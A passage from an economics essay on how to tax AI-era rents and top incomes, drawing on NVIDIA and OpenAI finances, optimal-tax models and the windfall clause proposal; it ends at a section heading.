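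The clearest evidence of large profits comes from chips. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, rose slightly over the year, from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. NVIDIA's customers probably have few alternatives, since its sales about doubled without any drop in margin.

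Not all of this is rent. Investors backed NVIDIA for years before anyone knew how much AI would need its chips, and they also backed chip companies that failed. But NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion for the quarter. If they had doubled, its operating income would still have been over $68 billion. NVIDIA also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, so it does not appear to need all its profit to pay for the next chip.

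At that pace NVIDIA would make about $310 billion in profit in a year, roughly 0.26 percent of world product. If it had signed a windfall clause with the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, it would owe 1 percent of profits above $120 billion, or about $1.9 billion.

The companies that build the models look very different. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, although revenue had grown by around 50 percent. Revenue was about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

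A levy on AI developers' profits would have collected nothing from OpenAI that quarter. Much of what AI developers spend on computing becomes profit for chip companies, so an advocate of taxing AI rents should probably look at the whole supply chain. OpenAI could still earn rents later, since a company may lose money for years in order to dominate a market. Korinek and Lockwood expect that concentration in the AI industry may generate substantial monopoly rents. But a government that taxed all of those later profits as rent would ignore what investors had paid to get them.

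Taxing monopoly profits also doesn't lower the price the monopolist's customers pay. Suppose a company would make a profit of $6 billion by charging $20 a month for its AI model and $8 billion by charging $30. With a 50 percent tax on profit, it would keep $3 billion at the lower price and $4 billion at the higher one, so it would still charge $30. The tax is efficient in the sense that it makes nothing worse, but some people who would have paid $20 still go without the model. Korinek and Lockwood mention stricter antitrust enforcement as an alternative, which would turn the rent into lower prices instead of public revenue.

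### Successes that pay for failures

A quasi-rent looks like a rent once a project has succeeded, but nobody would have started the project without the prospect of earning it. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of returning 1,000, and otherwise returns nothing. Its average return is 100, so an investor who cares only about averages would be just willing to fund it. If the project succeeds, the investor makes a profit of 900, which people would call a windfall, but there was a 90 percent chance of losing the full 100.

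Now suppose the government takes half the profit of successful projects and doesn't compensate losses on failed ones. A success leaves the investor with 550 instead of 1,000. The average return falls to 55, well short of the cost, so the investor puts the money elsewhere and the government collects nothing from the project.

A cash-flow tax at the same rate in effect makes the government a partner that pays half the costs and receives half the returns. The government refunds 50 when the investor spends 100, and takes 500 if the project returns 1,000. The investor puts in 50 and has a 10 percent chance of getting back 500, which is 50 on average, so the project still breaks even.

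The government's average revenue from this project is zero, as it should be, because the project has no rent in it. Other projects have better odds. The table shows the investor's average gain from projects that all cost 100 and return 1,000 if they succeed:

| Chance of success | No tax | 50% levy on successes only | 50% cash-flow tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −45 | 0 |
| 15% | 50 | −17.5 | 25 |
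| 20% | 100 | 10 | 50 |

The levy stops every project with less than about an 18 percent chance of success. The cash-flow tax stops none of them, because it halves the investor's gain but never turns it into a loss. Even at a rate of 90 percent, the cash-flow tax would leave the investor in the 15 percent project with an average gain of 5. However, the levy collects an average of 90 from the project with a 20 percent chance, while the cash-flow tax collects only 50. Anyone who counts only the projects that went ahead may therefore conclude that the levy is the better source of revenue.

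Korinek and Lockwood say that a cash-flow tax can isolate rents in theory if companies deduct all their investment immediately and don't also deduct interest. They add that governments find it difficult to treat gains and losses symmetrically, which would mean refunding losses. At a rate of 50 percent, a full refund for OpenAI's third-quarter loss would have cost taxpayers more than $5 billion, though the exact figure would depend on how much the company spent on equipment in those months. Few legislators would vote to pay a company that much for losing money. Refunds would also reward anyone who could fake losses convincingly.

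Most governments instead let companies deduct past losses from later profits. That helps a company that survives, but a start-up that goes bankrupt has no later profits. A large company can offset losses on some projects against gains on others. If it runs ten of the projects with a 10 percent chance and one succeeds, it spends 1,000, receives 1,000 and has no profit to tax. If ten start-ups each ran one of those projects, the successful one would owe 450. A levy on company profits without refunds therefore gives investors a reason to prefer large, established AI companies over new ones.

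Even a perfect cash-flow tax can't refund costs that never appear in a company's accounts. Suppose the founder of the project with a 15 percent chance of success puts in unpaid evenings and worry, which the founder values at 30. Without a tax, the average gain of 50 exceeds that cost. A 50 percent cash-flow tax cuts the gain to 25, so the founder stays in a salaried job. The government refunds half the cost of the chips but can't do the same for the founder's time and worry. This is the problem Mirrlees studied, though such costs may be small compared with the billions an AI company spends on data centres.

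A government could also wait until a company has succeeded and then tax it by surprise. The investor has already spent the 100 and cannot take it back, so the 900 is now in effect a rent. But the people who fund the next project will expect the government to do it again, and will demand better odds before they invest. If OpenAI one day makes $200 billion a year, its profits will look like rents to the government of the day, but the chance of those profits is why investors are covering its losses in 2026.

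### Pay that comes from other people

High pay can also be a rent. A chief executive who spends a month negotiating a raise may produce nothing in that month, and the raise comes from shareholders or other employees. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, a discussion paper that became a 2014 journal article of the same name, work out what this does to the top tax rate. They split the elasticity of top incomes into three parts:

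- e₁ measures how much less real work people do when they keep less of their income.
- e₂ measures how much income they hide or relabel to avoid the tax.
- e₃ measures how much less effort they put into bargaining for higher pay.

Avoidance drops out of the calculation if the government closes the gaps that allow it, as Piketty and colleagues think it should. With no weight on what top earners lose, the best rate is then

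t = (1 + a × e₃) / (1 + a × (e₁ + e₃)).

This reduces to the familiar top-rate formula when there is no bargaining, because e₃ is then zero. If top earners do bargain, a tax rise has another benefit, because they bargain less and the money goes to other people.

The American top earners in Diamond and Saez averaged $1.2 million, $800,000 of it above the threshold. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.5 and the government raises the top rate from 73 to 74 percent. It collects $8,000 more from each top earner before anyone responds. Their average income then falls by about $22,200, so the government loses about $16,200 in tax. If the whole fall came from less work, the tax rise would be a mistake. But if three fifths of it came from less bargaining, other people would receive about $13,300 that used to go to the top earner. The government and those other people would together gain about $5,100,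 so the rate should go higher still.

Piketty and colleagues' preferred estimates are at most 0.2 for e₁, zero for e₂ and at least 0.3 for e₃. If a is 1.5, the best top rate is 1.45/1.75, or 83 percent. If the whole elasticity of 0.5 came from real work, the best rate would be 57 percent.

The split rests on a comparison of 18 rich countries since 1975. Those that cut their top tax rates most also saw the largest rise in the top 1 percent's share of income, so top incomes seem to respond strongly to tax rates. But these countries did not grow faster, which suggests that top earners were mostly getting a larger share of the same output. Avoidance doesn't seem to explain much of the American rise, since top shares grew about as much on a broad measure of income that includes capital gains. Piketty and colleagues call this an illustrative first step, not definitive proof. Growth rates differ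 between countries for many reasons, so a modest effect of taxes on growth could easily go undetected.

The 83 percent rate also depends on who gets the money back. The formula counts a dollar returned to other people as equal to a dollar of public revenue. Suppose an AI company pays a researcher $50 million to leave a rival where the researcher would have done equally good work. If a higher tax rate led to smaller offers like this, most of the savings would go to the company's shareholders. If they are so rich that an extra dollar to them counts for almost nothing, and the government doesn't tax their gain, the best rate falls back to 57 percent. If the government taxes their gain at 25 percent, the best rate is 64 percent.

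High pay does not always exceed what a person contributes. Researchers whose ideas spill over to other companies, for example, might receive less than they produce. In the bargaining model, the best top tax rate can be moderate if top earners are underpaid in this way.

### Where rent-seekers go

A tax on all high incomes may also push people from useful work into rent-seeking. Rothschild and Scheuer (2015), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, study people who divide their effort between the two when the tax office can see only their total income. They show that the tax should usually differ from the natural guess, which is the share of income that comes from rent-seeking multiplied by the part of each such dollar that comes at other people's expense.

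Suppose traders use AI to react to news a split second before their competitors, and they all share a fixed pot of profits, so whatever one gains the others lose. If a fifth of all income came from such trading, the best tax in the simplest version of the model would be 20 percent only if people never changed how they divide their effort between trading and other work. It would fall to 11 percent if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 1, and to 4 percent if it were 5. The best tax is lower when people can switch because the tax makes every trader work a little less while the pot stays the same size. Each hour of trading then pays more relative to other work, so some programmers who were writing medical software move into trading.

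The effect can also go the other way. If rent-seekers mainly hurt productive people, for example by using AI to flood small companies with baseless legal claims, then less rent-seeking makes productive work more rewarding. People move into productive work, so the best tax is higher than the natural guess. When Rothschild and Scheuer fitted their model to American data, with law and finance as the rent-seeking sectors, these shifts between types of work sometimes mattered about as much as the original correction.

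The 2011 version of *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* shows that optimal top tax rates can be modest even if everyone with a high income is an unproductive rent-seeker and the government cares a great deal about equality. Low rates encourage existing rent-seekers to work hard, which leaves less rent for others to capture and so keeps them in useful jobs.

Evidence that many top incomes are rents doesn't by itself justify a high general tax on top incomes. The government also has to know whom the rent-seekers harm and how easily people move between activities. This objection applies only to taxes that treat rents and other income alike. If the government could see rent-seeking income separately, Rothschild and Scheuer would have it tax that income directly, at a rate that fully reflects the harm. Their work therefore favours narrow taxes on identifiable AI rents over a higher rate on everyone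 who is rich.

### Top incomes as gambles

Two equally able people might join different AI start-ups, and only one of them gets rich. Kindermann and Krueger argue for a high top tax rate as insurance against such luck, but they assume that taxes don't affect anyone's chance of getting lucky. In practice, taxes could affect it, because people choose whether to join a start-up or a government department.

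In the main model of Kocherlakota's *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* (posted by the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026), everyone starts out identical and has the same amount of time to divide among many tasks. The time a person puts into a task determines the probability of earning one particular income. Someone might put most of their time into tasks that lead to ordinary salaries and a little into one that leads to $50 million. All differences in income are therefore due to luck, but people choose how much risk to take.

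Three features of people's preferences matter for the result. A higher α means that they are less averse to risk. A higher ψ means that they are less willing to shift time from one task to another when the rewards change. A higher χ means that they find the tasks with very high incomes more burdensome. Kocherlakota proves that the best tax rate on the very rich approaches

t = 1 / (1 + α/ψ),

and that top incomes then have a Pareto tail with

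a = (χ − α)/ψ − 1.

Because people's choices produce this tail, the best response to a thicker one depends on why it became thicker. The table uses illustrative values. In each of the last three rows, one preference has changed from the starting point and a has fallen from 2 to 1.5:

| | α | ψ | χ | Pareto parameter (a) | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 67% |
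| People are less averse to risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| High-income tasks are less burdensome | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| People shift time less readily | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 71% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula would raise the top rate from 67 to 73 percent in all three cases. In Kocherlakota's model, people who are less averse to risk should have a lower top tax rate, even though their incomes are more unequal. They respond more strongly to the reward for success, so a high tax deters them from more of the gambles that sometimes produce very high incomes. They also place less value on the insurance the tax provides.

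Kocherlakota suggests that this could explain American history since 1980, when top tax rates fell from around 70 percent to about 35 percent while top incomes became more concentrated. If both rates were optimal at the time, the model implies a fall of 1.43 in *a*, which is roughly what happened. As evidence that people became less averse to risk, Kocherlakota cites the share of their portfolios that the top 1 percent of earners held in company shares and mutual funds, which rose from 21 percent in 1989 to 47 percent in 2024. Kocherlakota calls this evidence only suggestive, and it is rather thin support for halving a tax rate. Share prices rose a great deal over those years, which would have increased that percentage even for people who never made a decision about risk.

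If people differ in skill, meaning how burdensome they find high-income tasks, the same top rate still applies to the most able group, and to everyone if the differences are small enough.

This is probably the best model for a critic who accepts that AI fortunes are mostly luck and still opposes taxing them at very high rates. Even when everyone starts out equal, the best top rate is below 100 percent, because people would stop taking risks if they couldn't keep any of the gains. But a top rate of 20 percent would require α to be four times ψ, and nobody has measured ψ well. The model also concerns people's earnings from work, and a company that can spread its losses across thousands of investors may care much less about risk than an individual worker does.

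AI may well make very high incomes easier to reach, since a few people can now build a product that used to take hundreds. In the model, this most resembles a fall in χ, which makes top incomes more unequal but leaves the optimal top tax rate unchanged.

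## Gains that come from innovation

When a gamble on an AI start-up succeeds, people outside the company usually benefit too. Customers get a product worth more to them than its price, and other companies copy its ideas. A tax that discourages such gambles reduces these benefits. Neither Mirrlees's calculations nor the top-rate formula includes this loss, which is probably the best argument for low tax rates on AI gains.

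The public could lose a great deal if a tax deters innovation. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that American companies keep only a minuscule fraction of the value their innovations create for society. A 2004 version of the study put the share at about 2.2 percent. At that ratio, a company that makes $1 billion from an invention leaves about $44 billion of benefits to everyone else. A 50 percent levy on the profit would raise $500 million. If the levy had more than about a 1 percent chance of stopping the invention, the public should expect to lose more than it gained.

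But 2.2 percent is an average, and it doesn't measure how much innovation a tax would prevent. If another company made the same invention a year later, the public would lose only a year of the benefits. An AI company with few competitors might also keep much more than 2.2 percent. If it kept 20 percent, the public would expect to lose only if the levy had more than an 11 percent chance of stopping the invention.

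### Adding other people to the formula

Suppose other people gain x dollars whenever a top earner makes one more dollar. If a tax rise then causes a top earner to make a dollar less, the public loses t in tax and other people lose x. Putting t + x in place of t when calculating the cost of lost income turns the top-rate formula into

t = (1 − g − a × e × x) / (1 − g + a × e).

The best rate is lower if x is positive and higher if x is negative. For example, x is negative when high pay comes from bargaining, because the top earner's gain is someone else's loss.

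With a at 1.5, e at 0.25 and g at zero, the best rate falls from 73 percent to 45 percent if x is 1, and to 20 percent if x is 1.93. A critic of windfall levies can argue for a low rate even if most top earners aren't inventors. Suppose 5 percent of the income that a tax discourages would have come from innovation, with an x of 44, and the rest has an x of zero. The average x is then 2.2, and the best rate is about 13 percent.

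### How ideas enter Jones's model

Nobody can observe x directly. Jones (2022), in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, uses a model of economic growth to work out how much everyone else loses. Output, Y, depends on the stock of ideas, A, the work of managers, M, and the work of everyone else, L:

Y = A^γ × M^ψ × L^(1 − ψ).

A hospital chain that wants to treat twice as many patients needs twice as many nurses and managers, but it can use the same scheduling software everywhere. In the model, doubling M and L therefore doubles output even with no new ideas, and any new ideas raise output further. The parameter γ measures the size of this further increase. If γ is 0.5, 10 percent more ideas raise output by about 5 percent.

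Entrepreneurs turn basic research, which the government pays for, into products and better ways of running a business. In the long run, the stock of ideas is proportional to their effort. The top tax rate doesn't change how many people become entrepreneurs or managers, but it affects how hard they work. If e is now the elasticity of their effort, then GDP rises by η percent when top earners keep one percent more of an extra dollar, where

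η = (γ + ψ) × e.

Jones sets ψ at 0.15. It has to be fairly small because managers, workers and capital all contribute to the same output and their exponents must add up to one. No such limit applies to γ, so ideas can matter much more than management.

Suppose γ is 0.5, e is 0.2, and the government cuts the top rate from 75 to 50 percent. Entrepreneurs keep twice as much of each extra dollar and work 15 percent harder, which raises GDP by about 7 percent in the long run. The top rate applies to about 10 percent of GDP, so before anyone responds the government loses 2.5 percent of GDP in revenue. If the bottom 90 percent of people bear that loss, it costs them about 2.8 percent of their income. They still gain overall, because their incomes rise by about 7 percent.

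### The rates with and without ideas

For a government that wants as much revenue as possible, the best top rate in this model is

t = (1 − t₀ × η × (1 − s)/b) / (1 + a × η).

Here t₀ is the tax rate on ordinary income, s is the share of GDP going to top earners, and b is the share of GDP to which the top rate applies. Jones sets them at 20, 15 and 10 percent. The new term in the numerator is the tax revenue the government loses on ordinary incomes when entrepreneurs produce fewer ideas.

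Workers lose more than this tax revenue, because their own pay falls too. Jones therefore also calculates the top rate that is best for workers and the one that is best for total well-being, when the government has to raise 20 percent of GDP. These are the results when e is 0.2:

| Importance of ideas (γ) | Most revenue | Best for workers | Greatest total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 76% | 77% |
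| 1/8 | 84% | 57% | 59% |
| 1/4 | 77% | 40% | 42% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 9% | 12% |
| 1 | 45% | −43% | −40% |

Ideas alone lower the optimal top tax rate from 76 to 9 percent in the column for workers. Jones emphasises the fall from 91 to 9 percent, but those two rates serve different goals. In a variant where a high tax reduces top earners' consumption by more, the rate that maximises total well-being is −17 percent when γ is 0.5, so the government would subsidise the highest incomes.

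This is the first credible argument for a top rate below 20 percent that holds even with a thick tail of incomes and a moderate response to taxes, but the result depends heavily on γ and e. With γ at 0.5, the top rate that is best for workers is 50 percent if e is 0.1 and −26 percent if e is 0.3.

The value of γ is especially uncertain. Income per person grows by 1 to 2 percent a year and the number of researchers by 1 to 4 percent, which suggests to Jones that the combined importance of applied and basic ideas is between a quarter and two. It is far from obvious how to divide that total between them. Published estimates of the total range from 0.17 to 1.3. Jones says the aim is to show that future estimates of the top rate should take ideas into account, rather than to estimate the correct rate.

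AI could also change b, the share of GDP to which the top rate applies. If b rose from 10 to 30 percent, top earners' total share tripled with it, and nothing else in the model changed, Jones's formula would give a best rate for workers of 66 percent instead of 9. A given tax rate would discourage no more innovation than before but would raise three times as much revenue. The best rate would return to 9 percent only if γ rose to about 2.6, well above any value Jones considers. The model therefore supports low top rates on AI fortunes only if the ideas behind them are worth far more to everyone else than the ideas behind today's fortunes.

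American history provides little obvious evidence that top tax rates have a large effect on growth. The top rate exceeded 90 percent for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when growth was fast, and growth slowed in the decades when top rates fell. Jones replies that the government also invested heavily in basic research after the war, and that growth might have slowed even more without the tax cuts. A gain of 7 percent over thirty years would add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which would be easy to miss.

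### Do inventors respond to taxes?

In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2021), Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues have much better data on this question. They traced 1.74 million American inventors and their 2.78 million patents from 1940 to 2000. To separate the effect of taxes from other differences between states, they compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also looked at changes in total tax that came only from federal reforms, which no single state's economy is likely to have caused.

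When inventors keep 10 percent more of an extra dollar, they produce about 8 percent more patents, of about the same average quality. Inventors who work for companies also respond to corporate tax, with an elasticity of about 0.5. If that elasticity held for much larger changes, halving the share of profit that companies keep would reduce these inventors' patents by nearly 30 percent.

The effects on whole states are larger, with elasticities of up to 1.8 for personal tax and 2.8 for corporate tax, partly because inventors move between states. For corporate tax, these moves account for most of the effect, so other states gain most of what one state loses. Akcigit and colleagues also report earlier work on star inventors, which found that the number of foreign inventors in a country has an elasticity of about 1, compared with only 0.03 for domestic inventors. A high top rate is therefore a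 greater risk for a country with many foreign AI researchers than for one that trains its own.

Most inventors never earn enough to pay the top rate. Jones uses other estimates from the same project. In these, ordinary inventors have an elasticity of at most about 0.18 to the tax rate on high incomes, while the most prolific tenth have an elasticity of 0.8 or 0.9. The average is about 0.3 for patents and 0.15 for citations, so Jones's values of 0.1 to 0.3 are reasonable. But patent counts may miss much of what an AI company invents, and all these taxes applied to ordinary incomes and profits. A windfall clause takes very little until profits are enormous, and few inventors expect to work for a company whose profits grow that large.

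Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, are much less worried about top tax rates. They linked patent records for 1.2 million American inventors to tax returns and found that the best-paid 1 percent received more than 22 percent of all inventors' income. Inventors with the most cited patents also earned far more than others. In their model of career choice, lower top taxes do little for innovation.

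If talented people can predict their success, those who will succeed most expect to earn so much that they would become inventors at almost any tax rate. A tax cut attracts only people who were nearly indifferent about becoming inventors, and they tend to invent less. If people can't predict their success, an inventor's career offers a small chance of a large prize, and the tax matters only if they win it. For example, an engineer might expect to consume $4 million over a lifetime, with a small chance of another $100 million. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a tax that takes half the prize reduces the value of that chance to the engineer by only about a fifth.

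Many people also never consider becoming inventors. Children who move to an area with many inventors while they are young are more likely to become inventors, often in the same field as the people around them. Girls are more likely to invent in a field if women in the area do, but the number of male inventors there makes no difference. Bell and colleagues therefore expect mentoring and similar programmes to produce more important inventions than tax cuts would, though they don't know which programmes would work at a reasonable cost.

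Their conclusion about taxes is a prediction from the model, and they say they have no direct evidence for it. It covers only career choice. A star who would never have chosen another career may still work less, or move, when taxes rise, as Akcigit and colleagues found. Partly because of this work, Jones's model leaves out career choice and relies on effort alone. The lottery argument is weaker for investors than for engineers, because a fund can spread its risks across hundreds of start-ups.

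### Races, harms and wasted talent

In Jones's model, more effort always produces more ideas, but AI companies may spend much of their effort trying to be first. Suppose an invention is worth $10 billion a year to society, and the first company to make it earns $20 billion in total. If a rival would have made it six months later, the winner has added $5 billion of value. Everyone else, mostly the rival, is $15 billion worse off than if the winner had stayed out of the race, so x is −0.75. If all top incomes were like this, the best top rate would be 93 percent. If the rival would instead have made it five years after the winner, the winner would have added $50 billion of value, x would be 1.5 and the best rate would be 32 percent.

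Jones's full model allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, which lowers γ. If duplication halved γ from 0.5 to 0.25, the top tax rate that is best for workers would rise from 9 to 40 percent. Even complete duplication could raise it only to 76 percent, because the model doesn't include what a winner takes from a rival.

A high tax isn't always a good answer to a race, because when some rivals slow down, those who stay in have a better chance of winning. Rothschild and Scheuer found the same problem with rent-seekers who compete for a fixed pot, as did Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*. In the latter's model, the best top rate falls from 37 to 27.5 percent if financiers harm only other financiers.

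Harm to outsiders is a stronger reason for a higher rate. A company might make $10 billion by releasing a system before it has finished testing it, while its customers gain another $2 billion. If the release creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs a year of world economic output, about $120 trillion, the expected harm is $12 billion. Other people lose $10 billion on balance, so x is −1 and the formula gives a top rate of 100 percent. Society gains nothing from the profit, so there is no reason to leave the company an incentive to earn it. But a careful company with the same profit would pay the same tax. Safety rules, or a charge that depends on the risk, would discourage the dangerous release without discouraging useful products.

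The effect on talent depends on what people would otherwise do. Lockwood and colleagues divided American workers into twelve groups and used published studies to estimate how much each group's work benefits or harms other people. They estimated that for every dollar they earn, researchers create about $9.28 of benefits for others and teachers about $2.28, while people in finance cost others about 33 cents. The figure for researchers is mostly a guess based on the value of the longer lives that medical research has made possible.

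They then looked for the income tax that makes the economy most productive, ignoring equality. The best rate on incomes above $1 million is 37 percent, because a high rate narrows the gap in pay between finance and research, so more talented people choose research. This holds even though the average top earner benefits other people, since the few researchers with very high incomes do so much good. In a simpler version with three professions, the best top rate would be −17 percent if nobody could change profession and 103 percent if only the choice of profession mattered.

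These results also depend on the assumptions. The optimal top rate is 24 percent if research does much less good than in the main case, 60 percent if managers' pay comes partly at other people's expense, and about 12 percent if people who are good at one profession are often much less good at another.

In Lockwood and colleagues' 2005 data, a researcher had to earn about $400,000 to be in the best-paid 1 percent of the profession, compared with $2.1 million in finance. AI companies have since made some researchers extremely well paid, so a high top rate might now keep people out of research as well as finance. Suppose a scientist leaves a university job that pays $200,000 for an AI company that pays $5 million. At the ratio for research, the old work was worth about $1.9 million a year to other people. If the new work has the ratio that Lockwood and colleagues estimate for engineering, 15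 cents of benefit to others per dollar of pay, it is worth only $750,000 to them, and the move does harm. If the ratio for research still applies, the new work is worth $46 million to others. Pay alone isn't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

### When AI systems do the research

An AI system does not work less when its owner pays more tax, so the top rate on personal income should affect the supply of ideas less as AI systems do more research. If half of all ideas in Jones's model came from AI systems that ran regardless of the tax rate, a fall in entrepreneurs' effort would reduce the supply of ideas by half as much. With γ at 0.5, the best rate for workers would rise from 9 to 40 percent. If all ideas came from such systems, the best rate would be 76 percent.

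But someone has to pay for the computers, and in 2026 investors were still covering OpenAI's losses because they hoped for large profits later. A tax on those profits could reduce the number of chips used for research, even if it had no effect on how hard anyone worked. Investors may well respond more strongly than entrepreneurs do, since investors can move their money to another industry in a day.

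So the argument from innovation still applies, but more to company taxes than to taxes on top earnings. A cash-flow tax that refunds losses would not change investors' decisions. If AI research benefits other people, though, investors were already funding too little of it before the tax, because they ignored those benefits.

### Subsidies instead of low rates

A low top rate is an expensive way to encourage research, because lawyers, landlords and heirs benefit from it too. Lockwood and colleagues found that their best income tax raised welfare by only 1.2 percent compared with no income tax. When they added a subsidy for researchers' pay, the gain was 37 percent in one version of the model and nearly 100 percent in another. The best top tax rate was 42 percent in the first version and 80 percent, the highest they allowed, in the second. If a subsidy gives people enough incentive to innovate,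 high top rates may do little harm.

The size of these gains is hard to believe. In the first version, the subsidy multiplies researchers' pay several times over, and 45 percent of all skilled workers become researchers. Lockwood and colleagues warn that people could game such large subsidies, for example by calling ordinary work research. But smaller subsidies also appear worthwhile. Jones cites a study of American companies by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that used changes in state tax credits for research to estimate a 59 percent return to society.

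Subsidies can also raise the price of research inputs. If the number of able researchers is fixed, as Bell and colleagues note, companies that receive a subsidy may just bid up researchers' pay. If AI systems do the research, the scarce input might be chips. Given NVIDIA's margins, a subsidy for AI research could then go mostly to NVIDIA's profits until someone built more chip factories.

Jones's main objection is that subsidies miss much of the innovation that matters. In 2012, only 15 percent of American workers were at companies that did any official research and development, and Walmart reported spending nothing on it in 2018. A government can easily subsidise a laboratory, but would struggle to subsidise the idea of Uber before anyone had thought of it. Companies that build AI models are closer to laboratories, so they would be easier to subsidise than a clinic or shipping firm that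 finds a good use for a model.

This objection is much stronger against a high top income tax rate, which the owners of all those firms might have to pay, than against a windfall levy. Even Apple's 2018 profits were too small for the company to owe anything under the windfall schedule.

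## How a company pledge differs from a tax on earnings

Under the windfall schedule, a company with profits of 2 percent of world product would owe about a tenth of them, as O'Keefe and colleagues calculate. The table extends their calculation to other levels of profit, with world product at $120 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world product | Annual profits | Amount owed | Share of all profits |
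|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

The US federal government also taxes the company's profits at 21 percent and its rich shareholders' dividends at up to 23.8 percent. In 2020 a company could deduct charitable gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. Congress added a floor in 2025, so a company can now deduct only the part of its gifts between 1 and 10 percent of that income.

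Both limits affect a windfall clause. A company in the 1 percent band never owes more than 0.9 percent of its profits, so if it made no other gifts, it could not deduct any of its payment. Once profits pass about 1.9 percent of world product, the company owes more than 10 percent of them. After that, it can deduct only 9 cents more for each extra dollar of profit, whether it gives away 20 cents of that dollar or 50.

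This is what happens to an extra dollar of profit if taxable income equals profits and the company pays out whatever is left as dividends:

| | Clause | Corporate tax | Dividend tax | Shareholder keeps | Combined marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0¢ | 21¢ | 19¢ | 60¢ | 40% |
| 1% band | 1¢ | 21¢ | 19¢ | 59¢ | 41% |
| 20% band, above the deduction limit | 20¢ | 19¢ | 14¢ | 46¢ | 54% |
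| 50% band | 50¢ | 19¢ | 7¢ | 24¢ | 76% |

State taxes would raise these rates, but pension funds and charities pay no tax on their dividends, and shareholders can put off tax on a rising share price by not selling. The combined rate of 54 percent is well below the 73 percent that the top-rate formula gives with the usual values, while 76 percent is slightly above it. But that formula depends on how strongly people's reported incomes respond to taxes, and nobody has measured how investment in a company would respond to a rate that applies only above $1.2 trillion of profit.

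### Profits and earnings

An AI company pays its staff before it calculates its profits, so a researcher with a $5 million salary loses nothing to the clause and has the same reason to work as before. In the 50 percent band, a $10 million bonus reduces what the company owes by $5 million, which makes generous pay cheaper for shareholders. The clause also makes grand offices and unneeded data centres cheaper for them, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary capital spending as one way a company might hold its profits down.

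A windfall clause that uses ordinary accounting profits would take part of the normal return on useful investment. A company that spends $100 billion on a data centre, for example, normally deducts the cost over several years as the chips and buildings wear out. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting method open, but they want companies to be able to reinvest profits without a penalty. If signatories could deduct investment immediately, the clause would be closer to the cash-flow tax that economists recommend for rents, though it still wouldn't refund losses.

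Mirrlees's tax depends on what each person earns, whereas the clause depends on the size of the company. A teacher whose pension fund holds $1,000 of the company's shares gives up the same fraction of the dividend as a founder who holds $50 billion. An investor who spreads $50 billion across fifty companies too small to trigger the clause gives up nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause is an imperfect way to reach rich shareholders and see it as a complement to individual taxes and pledges.

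A company can refuse to sign a windfall clause, whereas nobody in the Mirrlees model can refuse the tax. A company will therefore sign only if it expects to be no worse off for doing so. That condition may limit a clause's rates more than any effect on work does. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company should be less willing to sign the more likely it thinks a windfall is, so a signature is some evidence that the company does not expect one. They suggest smaller obligations for companies with better prospects, which might persuade those companies to sign but would require the least from the companies most likely to have to pay.

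### Surprise levies and advance promises

In the Mirrlees model, people know the tax schedule when they decide how much to work. A surprise levy on an AI company that has already succeeded can't change the decisions that led to its success, but it makes investors demand better odds before they fund the next project.

The project in the earlier example costs 100 and returns 1,000 if it succeeds. If investors think there is an even chance of a surprise 50 percent levy on the profit, they expect to keep an average of 775 of the 1,000. They then need a 12.9 percent chance of success to break even, instead of 10 percent. Projects with odds between those two figures no longer go ahead, even if the government never intends to repeat the levy. The public then loses those projects and collects no revenue in exchange.

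A company that pledges part of its profits in advance does not break faith with investors, because they can account for the pledge before they invest. But the pledge still affects whether they invest. If an investment of 100 returns 1,000 on success and nothing on failure, a clause that takes 20 percent of the profit leaves investors with 820, so they need a 12.2 percent chance of success to break even. A clause that takes 50 percent raises this to about 18 percent, the same as a compulsory levy at that rate.

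The 20 percent promise therefore deters slightly fewer projects than an even chance of a surprise 50 percent tax. If signing a clause convinced investors that no surprise tax would come, it could increase investment. O'Keefe and colleagues think that governments may be less likely to tax a signatory heavily or seize its assets, partly because other countries would object to losing their share of the profits. This is plausible, but a contract between a company and a charitable fund does not bind a legislature, so investors might face both the clause and the tax. A promise made decades ahead also fixes the rate before anyone knows what the economy will be like.

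The promise must also hold once it becomes expensive. American courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities, and O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that shareholders in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would have about three years from signing to challenge the clause. They are less confident that it could be enforced against a company rich enough to bribe officials or overwhelm the courts. They suggest safeguards such as making the company pay the fund's legal fees and giving the fund access to any AI system that would help the company in litigation. If investors expect the company to escape its promise, the clause won't discourage investment, but it won't raise much money either.

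### The cost at the time of signing

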